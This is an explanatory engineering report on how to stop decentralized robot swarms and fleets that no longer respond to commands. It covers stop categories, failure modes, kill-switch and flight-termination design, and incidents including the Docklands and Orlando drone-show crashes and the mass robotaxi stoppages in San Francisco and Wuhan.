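# How to halt a decentralized robot swarm whose members no longer respond to commands

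## What stopping a swarm means, and why members fail to respond

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate without a central controller. Each robot runs its own program and reacts to its surroundings and to messages from its neighbours, and the group's behaviour results from these reactions. Engineers study swarms for jobs like crop monitoring, construction, and search and rescue.

A decentralized swarm has no central controller that an operator can switch off to stop all the robots. An operator who loses command of the swarm depends on stop functions already built into the robots, such as a separate kill switch or a timer that lands a robot after it loses radio contact. How well these work depends on what "stopped" should mean for the robot and why it isn't responding.

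### Control without a centre

*Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight of 100 four-rotor drones inside a circle of 125 m radius. Each drone flew at 6 m/s towards its own randomly chosen targets and broadcast its position, velocity and target over Wi-Fi ten times a second. An onboard computer used the broadcasts from nearby drones to calculate a velocity that would avoid them, then sent that velocity to the autopilot. Reception began to degrade beyond about 80 m, so each drone received mostly broadcasts from those around it. No computer calculated the traffic as a whole. No drones collided. Each drone also had an onboard fail-safe that flew it home or landed it immediately, depending on how serious an error it detected.

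The big drone light shows are something else. They can involve more than 5,000 drones, but as Balázs and colleagues point out, those drones follow pre-programmed paths and resolve no conflicts in the air. (The fleet that lost hundreds of drones at Melbourne's Docklands in 2023 was a show fleet.)

Some swarms have temporary leaders. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) built a swarm of ground robots and quadcopters whose members grant supervisory powers to one "brain" robot. Disabling the brain wouldn't stop the swarm, because the nearest robot takes over at once with the same goals.

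This robustness is much of the reason for building swarms, and it also makes them hard to stop. According to *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), studies that rely on a swarm's built-in tolerance of faults have usually shown it continuing its mission after some or many robots had failed. An operator who halts half of the members therefore can't expect the other half to stop too, so the stop has to reach every robot or be triggered within each one.

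### Safe states and stop categories

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. A small wheeled robot on an open floor usually reaches a safe state when it loses power, but a quadcopter stays up only while its rotors turn. The open-source drone autopilot PX4's manual page *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* warns that if someone throws the kill switch in flight, "the vehicle will start to fall!" Ignoring air resistance, a quadcopter that loses power at a height of 50 m hits the ground 3.2 seconds later at about 31 m/s. If it was flying level at 10 m/s, it lands about 32 m further on.

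Even for a ground robot, whether it is safe to stop without power depends partly on where it stops, because a dead robot can disrupt the others. *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (2025) studies wheeled robots digging in a crowded, narrow space, where one malfunctioning robot in a critical spot can cause cascading problems for the rest. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports that foraging swarms perform much worse after motor and sensor failures, and notes that broken robots can obstruct the others when nobody can remove them.

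A drone has more options. The PX4 autopilot lists them from least to most severe: hold position, return home, land, stop the motors, and "flight termination", which sets all outputs to preset values and can open a parachute. If two triggers fire at once, the autopilot takes the more severe action. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) bases the choice on what has failed. In its scheme, the drone hovers during a temporary loss of external services, and returns to base if communication is permanently lost or if an on-board fault occurs but navigation still works. If navigation fails but the drone can still control its path, it makes an emergency landing. It stops its engines and opens a parachute only when it can neither continue flying nor land safely.

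Makers of industrial machinery have standard names for these options. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, appears in Europe as *EN 60204-1* (2018) and defines three stop categories:

- Category 0: the machine's actuators lose power immediately, which makes the stop uncontrolled.
- Category 1: the machine uses its power to come to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off.
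- Category 2: the machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on.

IEC (2026) still lists the 2016 edition, with a 2021 amendment, as current. A hard stop is category 0. A soft stop can be category 1, as when a quadcopter lands and then switches off its motors, or category 2, as when it hovers.

Under the standard, an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, except on machines where cutting the power would create new risks. Such a machine may stay powered if something monitors the standstill and, should it fail, removes power without creating a hazard. A hovering quadcopter without a parachute can't meet that condition. Its battery is also running down, so hovering only delays some other kind of stop.

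*EN 60204-1* also requires emergency stops to be latched, meaning that a stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset permits a restart without causing one. A machine under wireless control must stop by itself if control is lost for a set time, which the designers derive from a risk assessment. According to a note in the standard, the machine may need to go to a predetermined state before stopping, which matters a good deal for flying robots.

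### Four reasons for silence

To the operator, an unresponsive robot is one that keeps going after the stop command was sent. This can have four different causes, and they defeat different safeguards.

A robot may fail to respond because distance, interference or jamming keeps the order from reaching it, even though the robot itself works normally. Any method that needs a direct message from the operator then fails, but on-board functions such as a timer or a stored boundary can still work. Timers act only after a delay, however. When a drone running PX4 loses its manual control signal, it keeps flying on the last command it received until a timeout expires, and by default it then holds position for a while before it returns or lands.

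The receiver or the computer may have failed. A failed receiver looks much like a lost link, but neither a stronger transmitter nor a neighbour repeating the order on the same frequency will help. A failed computer is much worse, because timers, boundaries and landing routines are mostly software and stop working if they run on that computer. A second computer helps. The quadcopters of Balázs and colleagues ran the traffic algorithm on one computer and the autopilot on another, so the autopilot could in principle still land the aircraft if the traffic computer failed.

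The actuators may be stuck. The order arrives and the computer acts on it, but a motor controller stays at its last setting or the steering jams. Improving the radio or the software won't fix this. Something has to cut the power between battery and motor, or the battery has to run out. PX4's automatic detection checks for motors that draw too little current and for motor controllers that send no data for 300 milliseconds, so it is better at catching a motor that has died than one that won't stop. By default, it takes no action in flight when it detects a fault.

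Finally, the member may be compromised, meaning that an attacker controls its software. It receives the order but keeps flying, and it may also acknowledge the order and falsely report that it has landed. An attacker with full control of the main computer can switch off a software timer or redraw a stored boundary. The remaining safeguards are hardware that the software can't override, the battery's limited charge, and outside intervention by other robots or people.

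Counting safeguards can mislead. A software timer and a software boundary on the same computer are two protections against a lost link, but both fail if the computer freezes or an attacker takes it over. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### Crash, partial and Byzantine failure

Computer scientists classify failures by how the failed part behaves. In a crash failure, the part stops working and sends nothing more. The term refers to the computer, and an aircraft may well stay in the air after its computer crashes. Stolte and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kopetz for the point that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer that controls it. By that definition, a quadcopter whose computer has gone silent while its rotors are still spinning is not in a safe state.

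In a partial failure, some parts of a robot stop working while others continue. For example, a robot may keep moving after its radio dies, or keep transmitting after its motors die. Swarms cope worse with partial failures than their reputation suggests, as earlier research cited in *Anticipating Degradation* had shown. Neighbours can ignore a completely dead robot, but a partly working one still takes part in the coordination and can disrupt it. Faults can also be intermittent, so a robot may miss the stop order and appear healthy a minute later. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* found no earlier method for detecting and repairing intermittent faults in swarms.

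A Byzantine member behaves arbitrarily and may send different information to different neighbours. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco et al., 2026), in which robots vote on whom to remove from the swarm, uses the term for both faulty and malicious robots. The robots had to estimate what share of a floor was white. "Naive" Byzantine robots always reported zero. "Smart" ones exploited an earlier defence that rejected any report more than 0.1 away from the group's average. They reported the average minus 0.09, which lowered the estimate without triggering the filter. A Byzantine member can also raise a false alarm to stop healthy robots, or suppress a real alarm. Procedures for reaching agreement tolerate only a limited share of such members.

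### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe robot is one that ends in the safe state when it loses power, signal or a component. A fail-operational robot carries on with its task after such a loss. Stolte and colleagues make the distinction exact by giving each combination of faults f a value o(f):

- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still does its job
- o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state and has stopped doing its job
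- o(f) = −1 otherwise

A system is fail-safe for the fault combination f if o(f) = 0. It is fail-operational if o(f) = 1 and its performance is at least normal, and fail-degraded if o(f) = 1 and its performance is below normal. Each label applies to a particular fault combination, so a quadcopter that lands itself when its radio fails is fail-safe for that fault but may be unsafe when its computer freezes.

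The terms "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" also apply to a particular level of the system. Stolte and colleagues take the example of a car's electronic steering with two motors. If motor A fails and exerts no force, it is fail-safe; if motor B can supply all the required force alone, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. Similarly, each robot in a swarm that parks itself after a fault is fail-safe, and the swarm goes on working without it. This is useful when one robot breaks down, but it becomes a problem when the operator wants all of them to stop.

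Designers face the same conflict inside each robot. PX4 lets users switch off the response to a lost manual control signal during autonomous missions. This is reasonable for a survey flight that loses its signal behind a hill, but it also means that a drone its operator can no longer control may have no timer left to stop it.

### Three measures

A stop function for a swarm has to do well on three measures, the first of which is the share of members halted. This share is h(t) = H(t)/N, where N is the number of members and H(t) is the number that, t seconds after the decision to stop, have reached the safe state and stayed there. Members aren't counted as halted just because they acknowledge the command, since a compromised member can send an acknowledgement and keep flying.

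The time until members halt is the earliest t at which h(t) reaches a chosen level, for example 95%. An average would hide the members that are slowest to halt, which are the dangerous ones.

The false-stop rate is the number of halts per robot per hour of operation that nobody intended and no danger required. Larger swarms have more false stops in total. If each robot averages one per 1,000 hours, a swarm of 100 averages one every ten hours, and if stops spread from robot to robot, each one halts the whole swarm. Most ways of improving the other two measures make this one worse. For example, a shorter timeout halts a lost robot sooner, but it also halts more robots that have only missed a few messages.

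### An invented example: 100 quadcopters

The following swarm is invented, and its numbers serve only to make the methods comparable:

- 100 quadcopters, flying at up to 10 m/s
- 15 minutes of charge left in each
- six neighbours within radio range of each
- a quarter of all messages lost
- five compromised members

Balázs and colleagues found that reception began to degrade at roughly 80 m. If the radios reach that far and each quadcopter has six neighbours, the swarm covers about a third of a square kilometre, some seven times the area of their test flight. Their simulations assumed a one-second reaction delay and braking at 6 m/s², so a quadcopter flying at 10 m/s would travel 10 m before reacting and another 8.3 m before coming to a hover. In 15 minutes at full speed it could cover 9 km.

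If the operator could still reach every quadcopter directly, and each message had an independent 25% chance of being lost, one landing order would reach about 71 of the 95 uncompromised members. After four transmissions, the expected number that had still not received the order would be 95 × 0.25⁴, or about 0.4. A few repetitions are therefore enough to deal with message loss, but they don't stop the five compromised members, which can keep h(t) at 0.95 until their batteries run out.

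## What happened when operators tried to stop real fleets

Most of the public evidence on stopping large fleets comes from drone light shows and robotaxi services, and neither is a swarm in the strict sense. Show drones take orders from one ground station, and a robotaxi treats the robotaxi ahead of it as ordinary traffic. These cases are therefore evidence about stop functions, radio links and the people giving the orders, but offer little evidence about how a halted robot would affect neighbours that were coordinating with it. Nor can a success rate be calculated from them, because there is no accident to investigate when a pilot stops a fleet without trouble.

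### Docklands, July 2023

On the evening of 14 July 2023, a crew launched 500 small quadcopters for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne's Docklands. They lost 427 of them in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had an unusually good record to work from, because the pilot had started a screen recording on the ground-control laptop. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) gives this timeline (an RPA is a remotely piloted aircraft):

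- 18:30:15: The pilot gives the launch command, and a ten-second countdown begins.
- About 18:30:40: The ground station shows 45 drones out of position. Another 78 join them over the next 30 seconds.
- 18:31:11: The fleet starts moving towards the show area, as programmed. Within 30 seconds, more than half of the drones are reporting errors.
- 18:31:43: The pilot orders the fleet to hold position. The command fails because the pilot hasn't selected any aircraft to receive it.
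- 18:31:48: A second hold command reaches every drone that is still connected to the ground station.
- 18:31:55: The pilot notices one drone flying away. The copilot takes control of it and shuts off its motors.
- 18:32:30 to 18:32:50: The ground station loses its connection to almost 400 drones.
- 18:40:11: The last working drone gets back to the launch site.

Wind caused the trouble. The manufacturer's limit for these drones was 8 m/s, and the wind reading on the laptop reached that limit ten seconds after the launch command. It peaked at 18.5 m/s as the drones moved out over the water. The software gave no alert, and neither pilot knew that the reading was on the screen. The pilot in command told the investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had seen it.

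The first attempt to stop the drones came about a minute after the first position errors. The selection mistake added another five-second delay, which probably made little difference because the wind was too strong for the drones to fly in. The delay could matter more in calmer air, because a quadcopter flying at 10 m/s covers 50 m in that time.

The second command reached its targets but didn't stop them. In loiter mode, a drone is supposed to hold its position and height until the pilot sends another command, but flight logs showed throttles at 100% and drones pitched at up to 53 degrees. According to the manufacturer, the motors could no longer provide enough lift, so the drones "moved up and down and slowly landed". The laptop still showed most of them as loitering when the connection dropped, so a count of drones in loiter mode would have greatly overestimated the share that had halted.

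A drone can hover only while it has thrust to spare. There is less evidence about the last seconds, because the operator could download logs only from drones that hadn't gone under water. The ATSB's summary attributes most of the descents to fail-safe modes, but the screen recording shows no change to those modes before contact was lost. Both could be true if the fail-safes started after the drones lost contact. Some drones may also have lost contact because they hit the water.

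#### Why the pilot didn't call them all home

The drones had six flight modes, including guided mode, in which a drone followed its programmed waypoints, and modes for loitering, landing directly below its current position, and returning to the launch site. The pilot could change the mode of one drone or the whole fleet, and a drone could change its own. A drone returned automatically if its battery ran low or if it crossed the geofence, a boundary stored in each drone. If it crossed the geofence and then failed to get back inside, it shut off its motors. After an autopilot failure, however, the pilot was supposed to order the return, and up to ten drones had that error at once, when the pilot had never seen it in more than one.

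When the link failed, many drones loitered, some headed back, and others, mainly those with critical errors, began landing where they were. Any of these reactions could be sensible for a single drone with a fault, but in a crowd they are a problem because a drone flying home may have to pass through others that are hovering or descending.

The ATSB notes that ordering the whole fleet home would likely have caused multiple collisions. The drones had no sensors for avoiding each other and flew as little as 1.5 m apart, so only accurate positions and timing kept them from colliding. Two paths could cross safely if the drones reached the crossing at different times, but a sudden order to return would have overridden that schedule.

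The risk of collision also grows much faster than the fleet, because N drones make N(N − 1)/2 pairs that might collide. Suppose each pair has a one-in-10,000 chance of colliding on the way home (an invented figure). Ten drones make 45 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is 0.0045. With 500 drones, there are 124,750 pairs and about 12 expected collisions. The invented swarm of 100 quadcopters would have 4,950 pairs and about 0.5 expected collisions, or fewer if its members could avoid each other in flight, as those of Balázs and colleagues did.

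The manufacturer's drones were meant to return singly or in small groups, but the operator's general emergency procedure listed ordering all aircraft to return as one way to bring a swarm down. The alternative was to order them all to land. Over Victoria Harbour that would have sunk most of the fleet, but boats were being kept out of the area below, so the water was arguably the safest place for the drones to come down. A pilot has an obvious reason to try a hold first, since it can be undone, unlike a ditching.

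After the mass loss of contact, over 400 drones in the fleet were showing errors. Seven were still trying to fly the show, perhaps because they had been out of contact when the hold command went out, and the pilot ordered them to return. The copilot used a kill switch on a hand controller to stop the one drone that flew away.

The ATSB also considered whether an attacker had taken control. It found no mode changes or commands except those from the pilot or the drones' own logic, so the accident offers no evidence about compromised members. The operator later added wind tests with single drones and several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue. The decision points may be more useful for stopping a fleet, because the crew must choose earlier, while the drones are still near the launch site.

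### Orlando and Sydney

On 21 December 2024, at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, a pilot decided not to stop a fleet of 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a hurried setup in which launch data failed to load on a handful of drones. The crew restarted the whole fleet shortly before the show and removed two drones that still had faults, but the file containing the final flight paths had never been sent to the fleet.

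The layers of drones rose unevenly. As they moved to form their first picture, some collided and fell, and one flew towards the audience and struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The pilot watched the remaining drones and their telemetry and let the show continue. He judged that finishing was safer for the audience and the aircraft than pausing, which would have taken several steps and left the crew to recover the airborne drones from wherever they were along their paths.

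The rest of the fleet finished the show and landed without further incident. The operator recovered about 42 of the affected drones, police found one, and five probably fell into the lake, so around 450 completed the show. This outcome is consistent with the pilot's judgement but doesn't prove it, because nobody can know how a pause would have gone. Letting the surviving drones continue was also a way of stopping them, because their programmed paths would land them within minutes and in a planned order. A decentralized swarm that generates its movements as it goes may have no programmed landing.

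Letting the show run could not help the child either. The child's safety depended on the distance between the drones and the crowd, and on some means of cutting the power to a stray drone in time. The operator's logs showed that the crew had rotated the show's position by 7 degrees, which brought the geofence too close to the audience. They had also set the fence to 5 m instead of the company's standard 1 m. Together these errors shrank the safety area. A rotation moves points further the further they are from the centre, so 7 degrees shifts a point 100 m away by about 12 m.

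The NTSB reached its conclusions in September 2026. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), a local television report, says that the crew had entered the wrong centre point in the show software and that investigators blamed configuration errors and poor oversight. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) adds that the NTSB found preventable errors before and during the show, and that the seven-year-old boy needed open-heart surgery. The crew had to configure the fence, which was meant to stop the drones, for each site, so the wrong centre point also put the fence in the wrong place.

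A third show went wrong over Sydney's Darling Harbour in May 2026, during the Vivid Sydney festival. Many drones in a fleet of about 1,000 flew out of formation, and almost 90 fell into the water. Nobody was hurt. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) notes that the failure "has been blamed on radio interference", but no official finding on the cause appears to be public. If interference was the cause, the case illustrates the risk of common-cause failure, because interference that disturbs navigation or communication can create the need for a stop and also block the stop command if it covers the operator's frequency.

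### Robotaxis that stopped in the road

Halting a fleet of wheeled vehicles looks much easier, but two mass stoppages of robotaxis suggest otherwise.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

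Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site that covered a hearing at City Hall on 2 March 2026. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that all 70 were on duty and each check took one minute, so they could handle 70 requests a minute. If 100 requests arrived each minute, the queue would grow by 30 a minute, and a car joining it after ten minutes would wait more than four minutes at its junction. A small excess of requests is enough to bring a fleet to a standstill if it lasts, even when no car is broken and nobody has ordered a stop.

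Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages to the state regulator. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, describes these as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 had entered the blackout area. That makes about two stoppages per car. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stopped robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

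The emergency services also struggled to get the cars moved. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The fleet had a central operator with the authority and technical means to direct every car, but the robotaxis were still unresponsive to the people standing next to them, because those people couldn't reach the operator.

Waymo delayed suspending the service because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. When it did suspend service, it told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. This stop went much better than the accidental one because the cars left the traffic lanes before halting, and the staggered return kept them from filling the streets all at once. But it required a working link and enough clear road for the cars to move, and the longer an operator waits, the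 less likely it is to have either.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith questions whether a car that pauses in a live lane has reached a safe state, which the industry standard for automated driving calls a "minimal risk condition". He has pushed for a minimum requirement for this condition that would rule out stopping where no human driver would stop. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that handles each car separately. Here the lack of coordination caused harm of its own. A swarm whose members can negotiate a way out might do better, if their coordination still works after the stop.

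On 18 November 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and the company again paused its San Francisco service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

#### Wuhan, March 2026

The stoppage in Wuhan, China, came closer to a fleet-wide halt. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on main roads across the city. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more.

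Some robotaxis had stopped on elevated roads, where passengers couldn't simply walk away. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that people were trapped for up to two hours. Police recorded no injuries, but Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*, drawing on reporting by *Wired*, counts at least three crashes. The stopped cars also endangered people outside the fleet. One driver said he hit a stationary robotaxi after the car in front of him swerved around it, leaving him almost no time to react.

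This case is especially relevant to timeouts and other automatic stops because a fail-safe probably halted the cars. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese account written 100 days later, attributes the halt to a break in communication with Baidu's cloud platform, after which the cars followed their "minimal risk" strategy and stopped where they were. If so, the fail-safe worked as designed, in about a hundred cars at the same time. Baidu hasn't confirmed this. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that the company had still not disclosed the cause or its fixes when service partly resumed in Wuhan's outer districts in August.

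This was a false stop, and measuring false stops only as a rate per robot doesn't show how many robots stop at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car has one false stop per 1,000 hours, and each stop lasts an hour. If the stops are independent, an average of one car is stopped at any moment, which hardly affects the city's traffic, and the chance of 100 stopping at once is practically zero. If the stops instead came from a shared cloud connection that failed for an hour once every 1,000 hours, the rate per car would be the same, but the whole fleet would stop for that hour.

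An operator choosing an automatic stop for a swarm therefore has to consider how many members a single event could stop, and where they would be. Without any automatic stop, cars that lost contact would keep driving. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft of a compulsory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires an automated driving system to use its on-board systems to handle the situation sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. For a robotaxi on an elevated road, that could mean driving to the next exit and parking before it switches itself off. Stopping this way takes longer and depends on the car's own computer and steering still working.

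## A separate kill switch on every robot

At Docklands, the hold command went to the same autopilots that were already having trouble flying the show. A stop command sent to an autopilot won't work once the autopilot has frozen or stopped accepting commands. The alternative is to give each robot a second, much simpler device that has its own radio and only cuts the power.

The US Army Research Laboratory built a separate kill switch for drone tests at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The laboratory's safety procedure assigned an operator and an observer to every aircraft, which becomes impractical as the fleet grows. Even with enough staff, an operator may not be able to tell which drone in a crowd is malfunctioning, and several may fail at once. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes the switch, which lets one person disable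 any single drone or all of them. A disabled drone will crash, but Marshall and Everson consider this better than letting it fly away.

### How the switch works

Each drone carries an "air unit" made of cheap off-the-shelf parts: a 915 MHz radio, a small Arduino processor, a battery and a relay. The relay is wired into the flight controller's power line. When the air unit receives a kill command, it opens the relay, which cuts power to the flight controller.

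The operator has a box with a toggle switch for each drone, a kill-all switch and a revive-all switch. Kill-all overrides the others. While a kill switch is on, the box repeats the command every 150 milliseconds, and an air unit needs to receive only one copy. The box also broadcasts a heartbeat request every 150 milliseconds, and each air unit replies with its number. If a unit misses 15 cycles in a row, or about 2.25 seconds, its light on the panel goes out.

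The revive command closes the relays again, but it can't rescue a falling drone, because the flight controller restarts with the motors disarmed. Before takeoff, a crew can kill and revive each drone to check its relay.

The air unit has its own processor and battery, so it can stop a drone whose flight controller has failed. It should also stop a compromised drone, provided the attacker hasn't reached the air unit too. In the invented swarm, the five compromised quadcopters would then fall with the other 95. However, each command is a single byte with no cryptographic signature, so an attacker with a suitable radio could crash the whole fleet.

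The relay cuts power only to the flight controller. The motor controllers have their own supply and presumably stop because they no longer receive instructions, so the switch may not stop a jammed motor controller. A relay between the main battery and the motors would stop it, but that relay would have to carry the full motor current.

### Bench and field tests

Marshall and Everson first tested eight air units on a bench, with an indicator light in place of each relay. Every kill took effect within a fraction of a second, even when they operated several switches together.

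They then took three units into an open field and attached one to a drone that stayed on the ground with its rotors running. The flight controller lost power almost immediately, but the rotors kept turning for about 2.5 seconds. A drone that held its course at 10 m/s for that long would travel 25 m before it began to fall, though it might not hold its course without a flight controller.

In the second field test, all three units controlled lights. One rode in a truck to the far end of the field, 664 m away, and still responded to the kill command within a fraction of a second. None of the tests used a flying drone, so Marshall and Everson recommend measuring the range in the air and each aircraft's response to a kill command before anyone relies on the system.

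The replies caused more trouble than the commands. The radio crashed if it received more than twenty 19-byte messages at once, so the designers cut every message to one byte. When many units answered together, the box still might pick up only four of eight replies, apparently at random. The kill commands still worked, but the lights confirming them sometimes came on late.

This would get much worse with a larger fleet. If the box could still pick up only four replies per cycle, but from 100 units, a healthy unit would have a 54% chance (0.96¹⁵) of missing 15 cycles in a row, so more than half of the heartbeat lights would be out at any moment. Marshall and Everson advise using a different radio for more than eight drones.

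A confirmation also doesn't prove that the drone has lost power. The air unit's published code sends one right after switching the relay's control pin, without checking whether the power is off, so a drone whose relay had stuck closed would confirm the kill and keep flying.

### Why silence never stops the drone

The relay is closed by default, so if the air unit's battery dies or its link drops, the drone keeps flying and the kill switch cannot stop it. By the definitions used earlier, the drone is fail-operational for these faults, not fail-safe.

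The designers chose this so that a fault in the kill switch wouldn't crash a healthy drone. In their field test, the heartbeat dropped out several times as the truck drove away, for up to a few seconds each time. If the unit had been on a flying drone and the relay had opened whenever the heartbeat stopped, the first dropout would have destroyed the drone. A flat battery in the air unit would have done the same.

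The drawback is that the switch fails when a drone flies away, which is the situation it was built for. At 10 m/s a drone covers 664 m in just over a minute. The radio's specification gives a range of 28 km with a clear line of sight, and Marshall and Everson expected better reception in the air than along the ground but hadn't verified this. Once the drone is out of range, the kill command can't reach it and the missing signal won't stop it. The heartbeat light shows the operator that the signal is lost, but the operator can then act only through the normal control link, if that still works.

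This default was defensible for the laboratory because it flew in restricted airspace and its autonomous drones had their own software fail-safes. It is harder to defend for a swarm that no longer responds to its operator, because the kill switch may be the only safeguard left.

### Flight termination systems

Missile and rocket ranges have handled the same problem for decades with flight termination systems, which shut down a vehicle's engines, force its control surfaces into a position that makes it fall, or blow it apart. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets common requirements for US test ranges, and they are much stricter than the Army's prototype could meet.

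A system must have a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. Showing this by trials alone would take 2,995 tests without a failure, since 0.999 raised to that power is just under 0.05. The standard instead treats the requirement as met if the system follows the standard's design rules and passes its component and pre-flight tests, so the figure is as much a judgement about engineering practice as a measured success rate.

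No single failure may disable the system, apart from approved exceptions for items such as antennas. This normally means two receivers, each with its own power supply and wiring. An Army air unit has one radio, one processor, one battery and one relay, and losing any of them can disable the switch. The standard also requires the receiver to accept an "arm" command before it will act on "terminate", which makes an accidental termination less likely. Most ranges allow a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination. If termination means the rotors have stopped, the Army switch took about ten times that long.

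The Range Commanders Council requires a vehicle that flies itself to have a dedicated termination link. If that link is lost, the vehicle must stay inside the area cleared for its flight, but it doesn't have to crash at once. A vehicle without an autopilot must become unstable when it loses its control link, so that it can't glide out of the area.

Some systems terminate automatically after losing power or the command link for a set time. To limit false stops, designers can connect the two receivers so that a lost signal triggers termination only if both have lost it. A command received by either one still works. If each receiver has a one-in-1,000 chance per flight of wrongly detecting a lost link, a swarm of 100 drones with one receiver each would average one false termination every ten flights. With two connected receivers that fail independently, it would average one every 10,000. This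 avoids much of the Army designers' dilemma but requires a second receiver on every drone, and interference that blocks both receivers will still bring the drone down.

*Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a US Federal Aviation Administration draft on commercial space launches, defines reliability as terminating when necessary and not terminating otherwise, so an accidental termination counts as a failure. Where a failure would endanger fewer people, the draft would accept a reliability of 0.900 at 95% confidence. Demonstrating that would take 29 trials without a failure.

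These figures apply to one vehicle, and the chance that at least one system fails grows with the size of the swarm. If each of 100 robots has a termination system that works with probability 0.999, the chance that all 100 work is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If each works with probability 0.900, that chance falls to about one in 38,000.

Few drone swarms have to meet the range standard. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) lets a range require an independent termination system when it is needed to keep an experimental drone inside its assigned airspace, but it excludes small drones flown under ordinary FAA rules.

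The European Union (2025) requires certain smaller drones, those in classes C5 and C6, to give the pilot a way to end the flight. Both this termination system and the means of activating it must be independent of the automatic flight control system. The termination system must force the drone down and prevent powered sideways movement. Tethered C5 drones are exempt. On a C6 drone, the termination system must also be independent of the system that keeps the drone within its permitted volume, so one fault shouldn't disable both.

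The C5 rules also require something to soften the impact, such as a parachute. This partly solves a problem Marshall and Everson leave open. They would prefer a "soft kill", after which the drone can still make a controlled landing, but that normally needs a working flight controller, and a kill switch is supposed to work without one. A parachute can open without a flight controller, but it also lets the drone drift, so the operator has to keep a larger area clear.

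### How often to repeat the command

Suppose a kill switch's radio misses each transmission with probability q, and that losses are independent. A robot then misses k transmissions in a row with probability qᵏ. The chance that all N robots receive at least one is:

(1 − qᵏ)ᴺ

With 100 robots and a 25% loss, the chance rises quickly with each repeat. The table below also shows what happens if each receiver has an independent 1% chance of being dead. The times assume the Army system's rate of 6.67 transmissions a second.

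| Transmissions | Time | All 100 stop, every receiver working | All 100 stop, 1% chance of each receiver being dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 s | almost never | almost never |
| 4 | 0.6 s | 68% | 25% |
| 6 | 0.9 s | 97.6% | 36% |
| 9 | about 1.4 s | 99.96% | 37% |

Nine transmissions are enough to reach all 100 robots with a probability above 0.999. A swarm of 1,000 would need ten. Even if half of all messages were lost, 17 transmissions would be enough for 100 robots and would take about 2.6 seconds.

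Dead receivers are a far bigger problem than lost messages. If each receiver has a 1% chance of being dead, the chance that all 100 work is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and repeating the message doesn't raise it. On average, one robot keeps going. For a 99% chance of stopping all 100, each robot's chance of having no working receiver must be about one in 10,000. Giving each robot two receivers that fail independently would achieve this, since 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

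Testing before takeoff helps too. The heartbeat shows which radios and processors are working, and a test kill shows whether the relay opens. A part can still fail between the test and the emergency, and the chance of that grows with the length of the flight.

### Why real losses come in clusters

The formula assumes that each transmission fails independently, but the Army's field test suggests otherwise. A heartbeat needs both a request and a reply. If each had an independent 25% chance of being lost, a unit would miss 15 heartbeats in a row about once in 18 hours. Marshall and Everson saw several dropouts during one test, and the dropouts stopped when the team turned the ground antenna to a better angle. The cause was evidently a weak signal in one direction, which affected every message until the team turned the antenna.

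Distance, hills and the robot's own body can also block a signal for seconds at a time, so a robot may miss all nine transmissions sent within 1.4 seconds. In an extreme case, 25 of the 100 robots would receive nothing and the other 75 would receive everything. The average loss would still be 25%, but 25 robots would miss the command after nine transmissions. If losses were independent, an average of 0.0004 robots would miss it.

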